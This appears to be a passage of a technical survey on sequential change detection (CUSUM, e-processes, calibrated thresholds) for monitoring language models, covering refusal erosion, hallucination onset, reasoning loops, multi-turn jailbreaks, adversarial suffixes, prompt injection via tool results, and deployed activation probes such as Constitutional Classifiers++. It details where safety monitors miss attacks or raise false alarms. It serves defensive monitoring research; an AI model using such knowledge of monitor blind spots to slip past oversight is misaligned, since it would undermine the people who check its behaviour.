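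E-valuator predicts whether a trace will end badly but doesn't estimate when it went wrong, though the two problems are related. A training set of harmful traces contains both early and late falls in the refusal signal, so the exact ratio would average over possible starting points. E-valuator's simple logistic regressions can only approximate this average. *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) turns a test of the whole stream into a change detector by restarting a classifier-based test at every step and taking the largest result.

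Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six datasets with three agents. It detected more failures than any other method that kept false alarms within the limit. On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, with a limit of 40%, it detected 78% of failing runs, compared with 36% for a calibrated threshold on the latest verifier score. This gap is partly because the threshold was stricter than the limit required, with a false-alarm rate of 12% compared with E-valuator's 31%. The limit and both false-alarm rates are far higher than a service could accept if each alarm blocked a user.

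*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds the evidence from simple rules instead of scores. For example, a rule might fire when an agent has repeated an action and its tool call has failed. The method bets on how often the rules fire and bounds both false alarms and misses. On a set of programming tasks, it saved 34% of a small coding agent's tokens. But it also stopped 14% of the runs that needed no intervention, so a valid bound doesn't guarantee an acceptably low false-alarm rate.

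### Calibrating a single threshold

It's also possible to skip the accumulation of evidence altogether. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, raise an alarm as soon as the latest safety score falls below a fixed threshold λ. They choose λ by conformal risk control, as the largest value for which

[n/(n + 1)] × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

Here n is the number of safe traces in the calibration set, R(λ) is the share of them that ever fall below λ, and ε is the tolerated false-alarm rate. The extra 1/(n + 1) covers the case where the next safe trace is worse than all the others. With 99 safe traces and ε = 5%, at most four of them may raise an alarm.

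The resulting false-alarm rate is at most 5% on average over all the calibration sets the developer could have drawn, but it can be higher for a particular set. With 99 traces and continuous scores, the true rate exceeds 5% for about 44% of calibration sets and exceeds 8% for about 9% of them. Schirmer and colleagues also tested a stricter version that keeps the rate within the limit for all but a chosen share of calibration sets. This version has a lower threshold, so it misses more real cases.

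The methods therefore limit different things:

| Method | What it requires | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM with h = ln γ | The distribution of scores on safe traces | Average run length |
| E-process | A bet that is never favourable on safe traces | The chance of any alarm in a safe trace |
| E-detector | The same kind of bet, restarted at every step | Average run length, and the chance of an alarm by a given step |
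| E-valuator with a calibrated threshold | Labelled safe and harmful traces | The chance of any alarm in a safe trace, for most calibration sets |
| Conformal risk control | Safe calibration traces | The chance of any alarm in a safe trace, averaged over calibration sets |

### A single threshold against sequential tests

Schirmer and colleagues compared their single threshold with two versions of E-valuator, one with Ville's threshold and one with a calibrated threshold. Every method received the same scores. In the first test, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Mistral model answered problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Haiku got 90% right and the Mistral model got 26%. A third model, trained to check mathematical reasoning, scored each step of their solutions.

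The other two tests concerned harmful content. In the first, Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, scored each turn of conversations in which people had tried to make a model misbehave. The second used FineHarm, a dataset of single exchanges, and a small model trained on that dataset judged harmfulness token by token.

Every method kept false alarms within the chosen limit except E-valuator with Ville's threshold, which exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions, presumably because its estimated ratios were not accurate enough. The stricter single threshold caught about as many wrong solutions as the calibrated E-valuator. On the harmful conversations, the calibrated E-valuator caught the most, while the single thresholds caught the most on FineHarm.

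The single thresholds also fired earlier in all the tests. On the MATH problems, they flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, while the E-valuators flagged them much later. This conflicts with the original E-valuator experiments, which also used MATH problems. With a false-alarm limit of 30%, E-valuator took 5.5 steps on average to stop a failing solution there, and the other methods took at least 6.8. The two studies used different models and verifiers and measured speed differently, so it's hard to say which result is more typical.

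The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of rule. Detection was nearly complete on FineHarm but stayed below 80% on the conversations, where the classifier had not been trained for the task. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the mathematics checker with the Mistral model's own confidence in its tokens, detection dropped from over 90% to about 50% at a false-alarm rate of around 30%.

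These results make a single calibrated threshold the baseline that any refusal detector should beat. They offer little evidence about CUSUM, which was not tested. The study had no labels for when a sequence went wrong. Its "detection delay" is the share of the sequence that has passed when a correct alarm comes, so a high value could mean either a slow detector or a late failure. The measure also excludes missed failures, which favours methods that catch only the obvious ones.

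How much CUSUM helps probably also depends on the type of score. A verifier scores all the text so far, so its latest score already combines the earlier evidence, and adding up such scores may gain little. A probe that reads one token's activation produces much noisier scores, so adding them up should help more.

A single threshold applied to such scores is a Shewhart chart, which is slow to detect modest drops, and a strict per-trace limit on false alarms makes it much slower. In the running example, keeping false alarms to 1% over 200 independent steps requires a threshold at a logit of −1.89. After the mean logit falls from 2 to 1, the threshold takes over 500 steps on average to detect the change, compared with about 20 for CUSUM.

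### From a good probe to a usable alarm

A limit on the false alarm rate per trace can still be the wrong limit, because one user may produce many traces. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* gives the example of an agent that tries the same task repeatedly. If each attempt has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten independent attempts have a 40% chance of at least one, and twenty have a 64% chance. If the attempts are not independent, the chance for ten could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. The developer therefore has to decide whether the limit applies to a trace, a task or a day of one user's activity, then calibrate on that unit.

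Each unit also counts only once towards the size of the calibration set. To certify a false-alarm rate of α with confidence 1 − δ, one needs at least

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

independent safe units. For 5% at 95% confidence this is 59. The reason is that the strictest threshold the data can support is the highest safe score in the set. If the set has 59 units, the chance that none of them reaches the top 5% of safe scores is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. A rate of 1% requires 299 units. Ten traces from the same prompt may count for little more than one.

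Checking the false-alarm rate afterwards takes just as much data. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that if a detector raises no alarms on twelve unchanged streams, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. A developer who sees no false alarms in a few dozen test traces therefore still knows little about whether the rate is near 1%.

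A well-calibrated alarm can still miss every unsafe case. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* reports a test of a probe that used an agent's activations to predict whether the agent would carry out an instruction planted in a web page or other tool result it had read. Each case consisted of ten attempts. The probe's AUROC was 0.922 on single attempts, but at the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate per case, it detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt.

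The test had two fewer cases than the minimum set in advance, and detecting zero out of 38 is still compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 8%. Even at that rate, the alarm would be of little use. The threshold depends on the few safe attempts with the highest scores, which have little effect on the AUROC. If those attempts score above most unsafe ones, a strict threshold misses nearly all the unsafe attempts.

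Calibration also failed to hold in the same test. The main activation probe's threshold was intended to give 10% false alarms, but the probe raised them on 18.7% of the safe cases, which suggests that the calibration and test cases differed. In another test, on web-browsing agents, the 23 independent safe units available for calibration were too few to certify even a 10% rate. The monitor therefore had no valid threshold and never raised an alarm, so its false-alarm rate of zero isn't evidence that it worked well.

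The results were better for refusal. Before Llama-3.2-3B had written anything, a probe on its activations predicted whether it would refuse, with an AUROC of 0.934. At thresholds set for 5% and 10% false alarms, the probe caught 72% and 78% of the coming refusals, with actual false-alarm rates of 1.8% and 8.7%. A predictor that used only the text of the request caught 61% and 74%. These are single predictions made before any reasoning, so they don't show how often a probe would raise a false alarm if it checked every token of a trace.

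Training the refusal probe for the low false-alarm range instead of for AUROC reduced its AUROC to 0.918 but raised detection at the 10% setting to 81%, with fewer false alarms. However, a version trained for the 5% setting caught 57% of refusals, down from 72%.

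## Tests of CUSUM on language models

No published study appears to have tested CUSUM on a refusal signal inside a reasoning trace. Some of the closest tests target a different failure, such as invented facts or endless repetition. The others use refusal-related activations but take only one reading per conversation turn. Most report how many failures the detector caught but don't measure its delay at a fixed false-alarm rate.

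### Detecting the start of a hallucination

Itkin measured delay most carefully. The data came from RAGTruth, a collection of answers that language models wrote from supplied source texts. Human annotators marked the invented passages, and the first marked token in an answer counts as the onset. Of the 2,700 test answers, 943 contained at least one such passage. Each token has 33 features, including text statistics, the log-probability of the token, and the output of a model that estimates whether a sentence follows from the source. None of the features is an activation, so a refusal probe could do better or worse.

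Itkin first checked whether the annotators' labels fit the change-point model. In a first-order Markov chain, the chance that the next token is invented depends only on whether the current one is. In RAGTruth this chance is about 0.4% after a faithful token and 91% after an invented one, so invented passages rarely start but tend to continue once they do. Letting the chance depend on two, three or four earlier labels improved the fit by less than 0.35% each time. However, the average invented passage has only about 11 tokens, which is short for a theory in which the change is permanent.

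By Itkin's estimate, the features of one invented token supply 3.5 nats of evidence. For an average run length of 100 tokens, Lorden's bound then gives a minimum delay of ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. Real detectors were much slower:

| Detector | Mean delay for onsets it caught | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, single threshold | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Boosted decision trees, single threshold | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
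| Recurrent network, single threshold | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

A textbook CUSUM that modelled the 33 features as independent normal variables took about 41 tokens to detect the change. Its assumed distributions were wrong, so it added up noise along with the evidence.

The recurrent network reads the tokens in order and keeps a running summary of them. At each token it outputs a probability p that the token is invented, and CUSUM adds up the logits:

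S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + logit(p_t) − k)

Here k is halfway between the average logit on faithful tokens and the average logit on invented ones. Itkin calls this a learned CUSUM. If a classifier is trained well enough on labelled tokens, its logit equals the log-likelihood ratio plus a constant, so the network can learn the increment, which has to be assumed in the textbook version. The network's running summary also retains evidence from earlier tokens, which explains why the network does nearly as well without the explicit sum.

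The delays in the table exclude onsets that the detector missed. If each miss counts as a delay lasting until the end of the answer, the mean delay rises to between 56 and 66 tokens, and the gap between the best and worst detectors shrinks to about ten tokens. An alarm before the onset also counts as a miss. De Negri and colleagues object that this gives no credit for a genuine early warning, which would be the most useful kind of alarm for refusal.

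A run length of 100 tokens is also very lax for answers of about 120 tokens. Under the exponential approximation, about 70% of entirely faithful answers would raise a false alarm. Itkin notes that limiting false alarms to 1% of answers would require a false-alarm rate of around one in 10,000 per token.

With so many false alarms, some correct detections will be due to chance. Suppose an answer has 125 tokens, the invented content starts after token 50, and a rule raises alarms at random, once per 100 tokens on average. Its first alarm comes after the onset in about 32% of such answers, with an average delay of 33 tokens. The logistic regression's results are almost identical to these, so it may have done little better than chance. The recurrent network's much shorter delays are harder to explain by chance. De Negri and colleagues compare their own monitors with random alarms at the same false-alarm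 rate, and a test on refusal should do the same.

### Better scores or more accumulation?

The recurrent network with CUSUM was 19.3 tokens faster than logistic regression. Itkin split this gain into three steps. Replacing logistic regression with boosted decision trees, which can combine features in nonlinear ways but still judge each token separately, reduced the delay by 12.9 tokens. Running CUSUM on the trees' scores reduced it by another 4.5 tokens, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.8 to 7.1. Replacing the trees with the recurrent network reduced it by a further 1.9 tokens, which could be due to chance.

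About two thirds of the gain came from a better score for each token and about a quarter from accumulation. The split is approximate because each delay is an average over a different set of caught onsets. Still, CUSUM also shortened the delay by 4.5 tokens when run on the logistic regression's scores, and by 3.4 on average when Itkin retrained the detectors with five random seeds. For refusal, the split suggests improving the probe before refining the accumulation rule.

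Even the best detector had a delay about nine times the theoretical minimum, mainly because its score carries only 0.78 nats of information per token, compared with an estimated 3.5 in the features. At 0.78 nats per token, the first-order formula predicts a delay of 5.9 tokens. Applying a monotonic transformation to the score raised this rate by only 12%. Itkin also added a feature that measures how much repeated samples from the model contradict a sentence. It contributed an estimated 0.83 nats of new information, but the retrained detector was no faster.

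The information these scores miss seems to be mostly in how widely the features vary. Faithful and invented tokens differ more in this spread than in the features' averages, and the averages alone account for only about 0.4 of the 3.5 nats. A running sum of scores mainly detects a shift in the average. When Itkin ran CUSUM on a statistic sensitive to changes in spread, it detected 6.5 percentage points more onsets than the boosted trees did. If erosion makes a refusal score more erratic without lowering its average much, an ordinary CUSUM on that score could miss it too.

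The other complication is that neighbouring scores depend on each other. On faithful text, consecutive scores from the recurrent network have a correlation of 0.94, and in the long run about 22 of them carry as much information as one independent score. The formula predicts a delay of 126 tokens if corrected for this dependence and 5.9 if not, while the observed delay was 11.5. Itkin attributes this to the detector reacting to the onset before the correlation takes full effect, much as the first score after a sudden fall is unusually informative.

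That explanation is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the formula's error. A delay of 126 tokens would run past the end of most of these answers and count as a miss, so the observed average includes only short delays. Neither formula can be relied on to predict the delay on a refusal signal. Running the detector on real traces with labelled onsets would give a better estimate.

### A probe inside the reasoning trace

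The test most similar in set-up to a refusal monitor detects repetition. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models that repeat the same statements indefinitely. They wrote 700 problems that tend to cause this, such as logical paradoxes and long divisions. For each sentence of the reasoning trace, they averaged the last-layer activations and applied a linear probe trained to distinguish looping from normal text. They then used CUSUM to add up the amount by which each score exceeded the average on normal traces.

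In eight models, including R1-Llama-8B, the detector raised an alarm before 64 to 76% of the loops. On average, the alarm came 37 to 51 sentences (roughly 1,300 to 1,900 tokens) before the repetition. Early warning is possible because the models tend to restate the same ideas in different words before they repeat themselves exactly. The excuses in s1.1-7B might be a comparable early stage for refusal, but nobody has measured how much warning they give.

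CUSUM raised false alarms on 24 to 34% of normal traces when Duan and colleagues required the sum to stay above the threshold for several sentences in a row, and on 40 to 62% when one sentence was enough. These rates would be more troublesome if loops were rare, but half of the test traces contained them. If 2% of traces looped, a detector that caught 75% of them and raised false alarms on 30% of the rest would be correct in about one alarm in twenty. Harmful losses of refusal are probably rare as well, so a detector for them could have the same problem.

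De Negri and colleagues obtained early warnings of a similar failure without accumulating scores. They trained linear probes to signal a loop from 256 tokens before it began, and set a single threshold at which 5% of healthy responses raised an alarm. In Apertus-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the first alarm typically came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop. In Mistral-7B, it typically came after the loop had begun. They tested ordinary chat models on different prompts from those Duan and colleagues used, so comparing the two studies doesn't show whether CUSUM helps. Duan and colleagues didn't compare CUSUM with a single threshold on the same scores.

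### Refusal-related activations over a conversation

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used the signal closest to refusal. Its detector is designed to detect attacks that spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. Before each reply, it takes an activation from layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary chat model, and projects it onto five directions associated with refusal. A small network combines these projections with other information from the same activation into a risk score between 0 and 1. CUSUM then subtracts the average logit in benign conversations from the score's logit and adds the difference to a running total.

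If the sum is high but still below the threshold, the detector simulates the next three turns. It draws eight continuations from messages in known attacks and eight from benign conversations, and predicts how the sum would change in each. A large gap between the two groups' predicted sums suggests that the conversation is vulnerable and triggers an early alarm.

Yan and colleagues defined the moment of compliance as the first reply that at least two of three safety classifiers labelled harmful. On three collections of attacks, the alarm came an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before compliance, with false alarms in 6.6 to 8.0% of benign conversations. These conversations covered the same topics as the attacks, so the detector couldn't distinguish them from attacks by subject matter alone.

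This lead was 1.11 turns on the main benchmark, but it depends heavily on the definition of compliance. If compliance means the first reply that any one of the classifiers labeled harmful, the same alarms came 1.53 turns after it. Part of the apparent lead may therefore fall after the model has started to comply.

CUSUM made the detector slower but more selective. Removing it increased the lead on the main benchmark from 1.11 to 1.49 turns and raised the false-alarm rate from 7.9 to 13.8%. A stricter threshold on the individual scores might have had the same effect as CUSUM. The experiment doesn't rule this out because it didn't compare the two versions at equal false-alarm rates. The simulation had a clearer benefit, since removing it cut the lead from 1.11 to 0.53 turns and also increased false alarms.

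These conversations average about five turns, so CUSUM has very few scores to add up. A reasoning trace has hundreds or thousands of tokens, which give CUSUM more scores but also many more chances for a false alarm. Without the refusal directions, the lead fell to 0.33 turns and false alarms nearly doubled. This is probably the result that best transfers to reasoning traces.

### Entropy as the signal

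CUSUM can also track entropy, which measures a model's uncertainty about the next token. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) used this approach to find adversarial suffixes, the optimised strings that some jailbreaks append to a request. Their detector compares the entropy at each token of the user's message with the typical entropy in the system prompt, the fixed instructions that precede the message, and adds up the standardised differences.

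One test of CUSUM used 1,012 attacks and 1,012 benign prompts, chosen so that average predictability did not help tell them apart. CUSUM's F1 score was between 0.77 and 0.85 in six chat models, compared with 0.74 to 0.83 for the best rival method, which looks for short stretches of surprising text. In Llama-2-7B, 80% of the prompts that raised an alarm were attacks, and in all of these attacks the alarm came inside the suffix.

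Accumulation helped far more here than in Itkin's test. In Llama-2-7B, a threshold on single-token entropies had an F1 of 0.70, while CUSUM on the same entropies had 0.82. F1 rose from 0.73 to 0.87 when the signal was each token's negative log-probability. One likely reason for the larger gains is that a single entropy value is a crude score, whereas Itkin's trees had already combined 33 features. A refusal score from one token's activation is probably less crude than an entropy value but cruder than the trees' output.

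*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* also runs CUSUM on entropy, but within the reasoning trace, to end reasoning early once it has settled. After each step, it prompts the model for its current answer and averages the entropy over the answer's tokens. Histograms from 100 traces supply the entropy distributions before and after the model becomes confident, so the increment is an estimated log-likelihood ratio, as in standard CUSUM.

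Stopping at the alarm saved 11.1% of the tokens across three models and three sets of hard mathematics and science questions. Average accuracy was 63.1%, compared with 64.3% for complete reasoning and 59.8% for the better of two other stopping rules. The alarms therefore came at useful moments, but the experiments didn't measure the delay between the change and the alarm.

The evidence for a sudden change is also weaker than the average curve suggests. The researchers drew that curve by aligning the traces at the point where each one's entropy fell most sharply. Traces that only fluctuate at random would also show a drop there after such an alignment. The rise in accuracy at the same point, from below 20% to above 60%, is better evidence of a real change.

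Asking for an answer after every step could also help monitor refusal. A monitor could close a copy of the trace after each step and read Yin and colleagues' refusal probe at the closing tokens, where it is known to work. The extra computation may be acceptable. In one timing test of the entropy method, total running time fell from 504 to 419 seconds despite the repeated requests for an answer. But the refusal cliff appears at those same closing tokens, so the monitor would need a baseline for normal scores after an unfinished trace.

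### Why a model's own token probabilities can mislead

Token log-probabilities worked well on adversarial suffixes but are a poor signal for text that the model writes itself. Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, explain why. Suppose a monitor adds up

D = ln p + H

where p is the probability of the token that the model chose and H is the entropy at that position. If the model draws the token from the same distribution, ln p averages exactly −H, so D averages zero. For example, if the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, D is about +0.22 nine times in ten and −1.98 otherwise, and the two cancel out on average.

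This holds whether the reasoning is good or bad and whether the model is refusing or complying. The sum has no drift before or after a change, so CUSUM has nothing to accumulate. Suffixes are different because an attacker chose the tokens, and their surprisal may be higher than the model's entropy implies.

When a model repeats itself with complete confidence, ln p and H are both near zero and the sum barely changes. In simulated token streams, a monitor based on D raised an alarm in 42% of confident loops and 63% of healthy streams. The researchers designed these streams to isolate this problem, so the percentages don't predict performance on real text.

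Their replacement gives each token an alarm score a between 0 and 1, based on repeated phrases and sudden rises in entropy. The detector adds up bets on that score and resets at zero:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ln[1 + λ(a_t − μ)])

Here μ is the level that counts as normal and λ sets the size of the bet. If the expected score, given everything before it, never exceeded μ, the bets without the reset would form an e-process, and Ville's inequality would limit false alarms. Ettifouri and colleagues don't claim this guarantee for their detector, because the score depends strongly on earlier text and the reset changes the process.

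One test of CUSUM used 100 school-level mathematics problems and a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, run both at full precision and with its weights quantized to four bits each. With μ at 0.15, the detector raised an alarm on 93 to 95% of traces. With μ raised to 0.41, the 90th percentile of scores on healthy traces, about 60% of alarms came on traces that failed, compared with an overall failure rate of 38%. This was a modest improvement on chance, but the false-alarm rate remained above the nominal 5%.

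After an alarm, the system deleted the latest tokens and tried again. The quantized model's accuracy rose from 63% to 69%, which is not statistically significant with 100 problems. The model also used 28% more tokens. Exact loops were rare. The most common failure was running out of tokens before finishing, which the repetition score was not designed to detect.

*CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding* (Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up by the same team, combined six features over windows of 64 tokens. It compared each window with healthy windows from the same part of a trace, since normal values vary with position. Across 1,500 solutions to problems from the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from 54.7% to 56.4%, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 0.5 to 2.8 points. Intervening at random produced no gain.

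The benefit disappeared on Omni-MATH, a harder benchmark, where accuracy was 16.7% without the monitor and 16.6% with it. Keeping false alarms near 5% there required a threshold of 47.7 instead of 11.4. CUSUM's reset may not have mattered much. In an exploratory comparison on 500 MATH problems, the versions with and without the reset both reached 56.2% accuracy, and the version without it intervened less often.

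### Thresholds and reference values

The tests set thresholds too differently for their results to be ranked. Only Itkin matched the detectors on false alarms before comparing their delays.

| Test | Signal | Unit of time | How the threshold was set | Delay at a fixed false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itkin | Score from 33 external features | Token | To give a chosen average run length | Yes |
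| Duan and colleagues | Probe on last-layer activations | Sentence | Relative to the highest sum on normal traces | No, only the lead before repetition |
| Yan and colleagues | Risk score from refusal-related activations | Conversation turn | No stated rule | No, only the lead before compliance |
| Alshaalan and Rodrigues | Next-token entropy in the prompt | Token | To maximise F1 | No, only where alarms fell |
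| *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics* | Entropy of the answer so far | Reasoning step | ln γ in theory, varied in the tests | No, only accuracy and tokens saved |
| Ettifouri and colleagues, first monitor | Repetition and rises in entropy | Token | Nominal 5% level, with μ from healthy traces | No |
| Ettifouri and colleagues, follow-up | Six features of the text and its probabilities | 64-token window | About 5% alarms on healthy traces | No, only accuracy |

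Even the thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate are uncertain. The MATH threshold is based on three false alarms among 62 healthy traces, which is compatible with an actual rate from about 1% to 13%.

CUSUM subtracts a reference value from each score. Duan and colleagues, Yan and colleagues, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues all set this value at or near the normal average, so the increments average about zero when nothing is wrong. In the classical theory they average less than zero, and this downward drift keeps false alarms rare. Without it, the sum wanders upwards by chance, and the average run length grows only with the square of the threshold instead of exponentially.

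In the running example, the typical refusal logit falls from 2 to 1. With the reference at the midpoint of 1.5 and a threshold of 6.9, CUSUM runs for an average of about 6,400 steps before a false alarm. Moving the reference to the normal average of 2 cuts this run length to about 65 steps. Raising the threshold to 30.5 increases it to 1,000, but CUSUM then takes about 31 steps to detect the drop, compared with 10 or 11 for a midpoint CUSUM with the same run length.

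This makes little difference over five conversation turns, but it could explain some of the false alarms that Duan and colleagues saw on traces of thousands of tokens. Their requirement that the sum stay high for several sentences doesn't restore the drift. Alshaalan and Rodrigues got even better F1 scores by setting the reference half a standard deviation below normal, but the sum then tends to rise on benign prompts too. That setting may suit classifying short prompts but would be a poor choice for a long reasoning trace. They acknowledge that none of CUSUM's guarantees on delay or false alarms apply to their method.

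### Monitoring many interactions

Xie argues that sequential alarms should become a central tool for monitoring deployed language models. The alarms would use one score per completed interaction instead of one per token, and each score can draw on the prompt, the response and any feedback that followed. Xie reports no experiment testing this proposal.

Xie argues that a test before release can't guarantee later behaviour, because users change, developers update the model or the documents it retrieves, and attackers try new methods. Xie would build the monitoring mainly on records that an outsider can observe, and treats activations as optional because they are specific to each model and often inaccessible. An alarm could lead to an audit, human review, recalibration or suspending a feature.

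Such a monitor could check a detector that stops harmful answers while a model is writing them, though it couldn't stop those answers itself. Suppose the detector raises an alarm on 1% of ordinary traces, and a model update doubles that rate. Each trace then gives only about 0.004 nats of evidence of the change. If CUSUM is set to average a million traces between false alarms, it would detect the change after roughly 3,500 traces, which a busy service might process within minutes. Xie notes that after a CUSUM alarm the old calibration may no longer be valid, so the operator would have to suspend the detector's guarantees and reset its thresholds.

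## Activation monitors already built for live use

Several AI developers already run probes on their models' activations while the models work. Google has deployed them in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first of four automated layers for monitoring the company's internal use of its models. Anthropic has tried a probe on a month of Claude's production traffic. These monitors are designed to detect harmful content, harmful intent or misaligned behaviour, not a fall in refusal. But like a refusal detector, they have to turn a noisy score for every token into a decision about when to intervene, without interrupting many legitimate users.

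### Averages, maxima and recurrent networks

Live monitors often average a probe's score over recent tokens. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues built for Constitutional Classifiers++ learns from logits averaged over a window of 16 tokens. In live use it switches to an exponential average:

A_t = α × s_t + (1 − α) × A_{t−1}

Here s_t is the latest logit and α is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. The switch saves memory because the monitor stores only one number per request instead of the last 16 logits. CUSUM would also need to store only one number per request.

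Both rules correspond to control charts that factories have used for decades. An alarm on a rolling mean is a moving-average chart, and an alarm on an exponential average is an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart. In 2025, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) applied the exponential average to probes with α = 0.5, which smooths out about as much noise as a three-token window. Matching a 16-token window requires α ≈ 0.12.

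The table shows how quickly such rules would detect the drop in the running example, where the typical refusal logit falls from 2 to 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The delays are approximate and assume independent scores. Each threshold allows one false alarm per 1,000 steps on average.

| Rule | Classical counterpart | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on each score | Shewhart chart | 55 steps |
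| Exponential average, α = 0.5 | EWMA chart | 17 steps |
| Exponential average, α = 0.12 | EWMA chart | 10 steps |
| Mean of the last 16 scores | Moving-average chart | 11 steps |
| CUSUM | CUSUM | 10 or 11 steps |

A well-chosen average therefore detects this drop about as fast as CUSUM, but CUSUM is faster in the worst case. Suppose a refusal logit falls to −2 and the alarm goes off when the exponential average drops below 0. With α = 0.12, this takes 6 tokens if the logit was at 2 before the fall, but 13 if it was at 8. A long stretch of very confident refusal delays the alarm, and CUSUM's reset prevents that delay.

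One of the Gemini probes takes an average over every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average as its score. This is a scan statistic, the natural test for a change that starts at an unknown point, lasts about ten tokens and then ends. It suits a short harmful passage in a long document. It is less suitable for a lasting erosion of the refusal signal, because it can't combine evidence from more than ten tokens.

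Taking the highest value so far doesn't delay the alarm, since that value crosses a threshold when the average first does. It also allows the same per-trace calibration as CUSUM.

Other probes use attention, which weights tokens by their content instead of their age. If z_i is a small vector of features computed from the activation at token i, the score is

Σ exp(q·z_i) × (v·z_i) / Σ exp(q·z_i)

where training chooses the vectors q and v, and the sums run over all tokens so far. The monitor can update both sums one token at a time, so this is cheap. But old tokens never fade. If a harmful token gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary one, another 148 ordinary tokens halve its influence, and after 19,000 of them its share is below 1%. An early token with a very large weight can also keep the score high long after the harm is over.

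A recurrent network can learn what to remember. The Iris Cyber Probe, described by Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, uses a simple kind called a minGRU. In its standard form, each entry of the network's memory follows

m_t = (1 − g_t) × m_{t−1} + g_t × c_t

where the network computes both the new content c_t and the gate g_t from the current token. This is an exponential average whose α changes from token to token. A gate near 0 preserves the memory, and a gate near 1 wipes it, much like CUSUM's reset. Unlike a running sum, however, the memory can't grow beyond the largest content it has received. Itkin's learned CUSUM keeps the explicit sum and places it after a recurrent network, whereas the Iris probe compares the network's score directly with a threshold.

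### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's probe is linear and takes in the activations of every layer at once. It has to score each token as it arrives, but its training labels apply only to whole exchanges. If two exchanges open with the same harmless text and only one turns harmful later, ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%, although nothing harmful has happened yet.

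Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by weighting the training error at each token by

e^(A_t/τ) / Σ e^(A_i/τ)

where A is the averaged logit for harm, τ is a constant (1 in their experiments), and the sum runs over the whole exchange. A token with a logit of 2 then gets about 400 times the weight of a token with a logit of −4. The probe can score the harmless opening as harmless at almost no cost. In an exchange that stays harmless, nearly all the weight falls on the highest scores, which are the ones that would cause a false alarm.

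They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to break Claude's safeguards on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chatbot conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The probe did worse without the averaging, without the weighting, or with fewer layers. The full probe nearly matched a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 but flagged more benign scientific requests.

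In the complete system, this probe is the first stage and the Haiku-based classifier is the second. An exchange that reaches the second stage gets a final score of

0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

The probe and the Haiku-based classifier had less overlap in their errors than two separate classifiers did, which helps explain why combining them worked better than using either alone.

From December 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic ran the system in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%, or about one in 110 of those escalated. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that examines every exchange. In about 1,700 hours of testing, attackers found one serious weakness, and no attack got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

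The same arrangement would help a CUSUM on a refusal signal. A detector allowed to flag 5.5% of safe traces instead of 0.05% needs about 4.7 nats less evidence, so it raises an alarm roughly nine steps sooner in the running example. The whole system works only if the second check clears nearly all of the resulting false alarms.

### Gemini's and OpenAI's probes

The Gemini probes score only the input, so they can't detect changes that occur while the model reasons. They are meant to distinguish requests for help with cyberattacks from legitimate security work, which often looks similar. The best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro when those models were prompted to classify the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

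The main difficulty was a shift in the kind of input. Google's researchers trained the probes on short prompts, because training on long ones to a similar standard increased the cost more than tenfold. On long prompts, attention probes then raised too many false alarms. The researchers obtained better results by replacing the attention-weighted average with a maximum:

score = sum over heads of the largest v·z_i at any token

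Each head has its own vector v and can respond to a different kind of evidence. Taking the maximum also keeps the surrounding text from diluting a harmful passage. Multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks remained difficult, and the paper recommends training on varied data as well as changing the architecture. A refusal probe trained on short examples could have the same problem with long reasoning traces.

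Google also combined the probe with a language model. Scores below a lower threshold count as harmless, scores above an upper threshold count as harmful, and the language model classifies the cases in between. Wald's sequential test also uses two thresholds, but it takes another observation when the score falls between them. When 8% of cases went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either model alone, although the uncertainty was large.

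*Training activation classifiers for safety and alignment* (November 2026), by Makelov and colleagues at OpenAI, describes the company's probes. According to Alfano and colleagues, the probes pass each token's activation through a small network, then take an attention-weighted average in which older tokens gradually lose weight. The rule is therefore a kind of EWMA chart in which a token's weight also depends on attention. The training labels apply to whole conversation turns.

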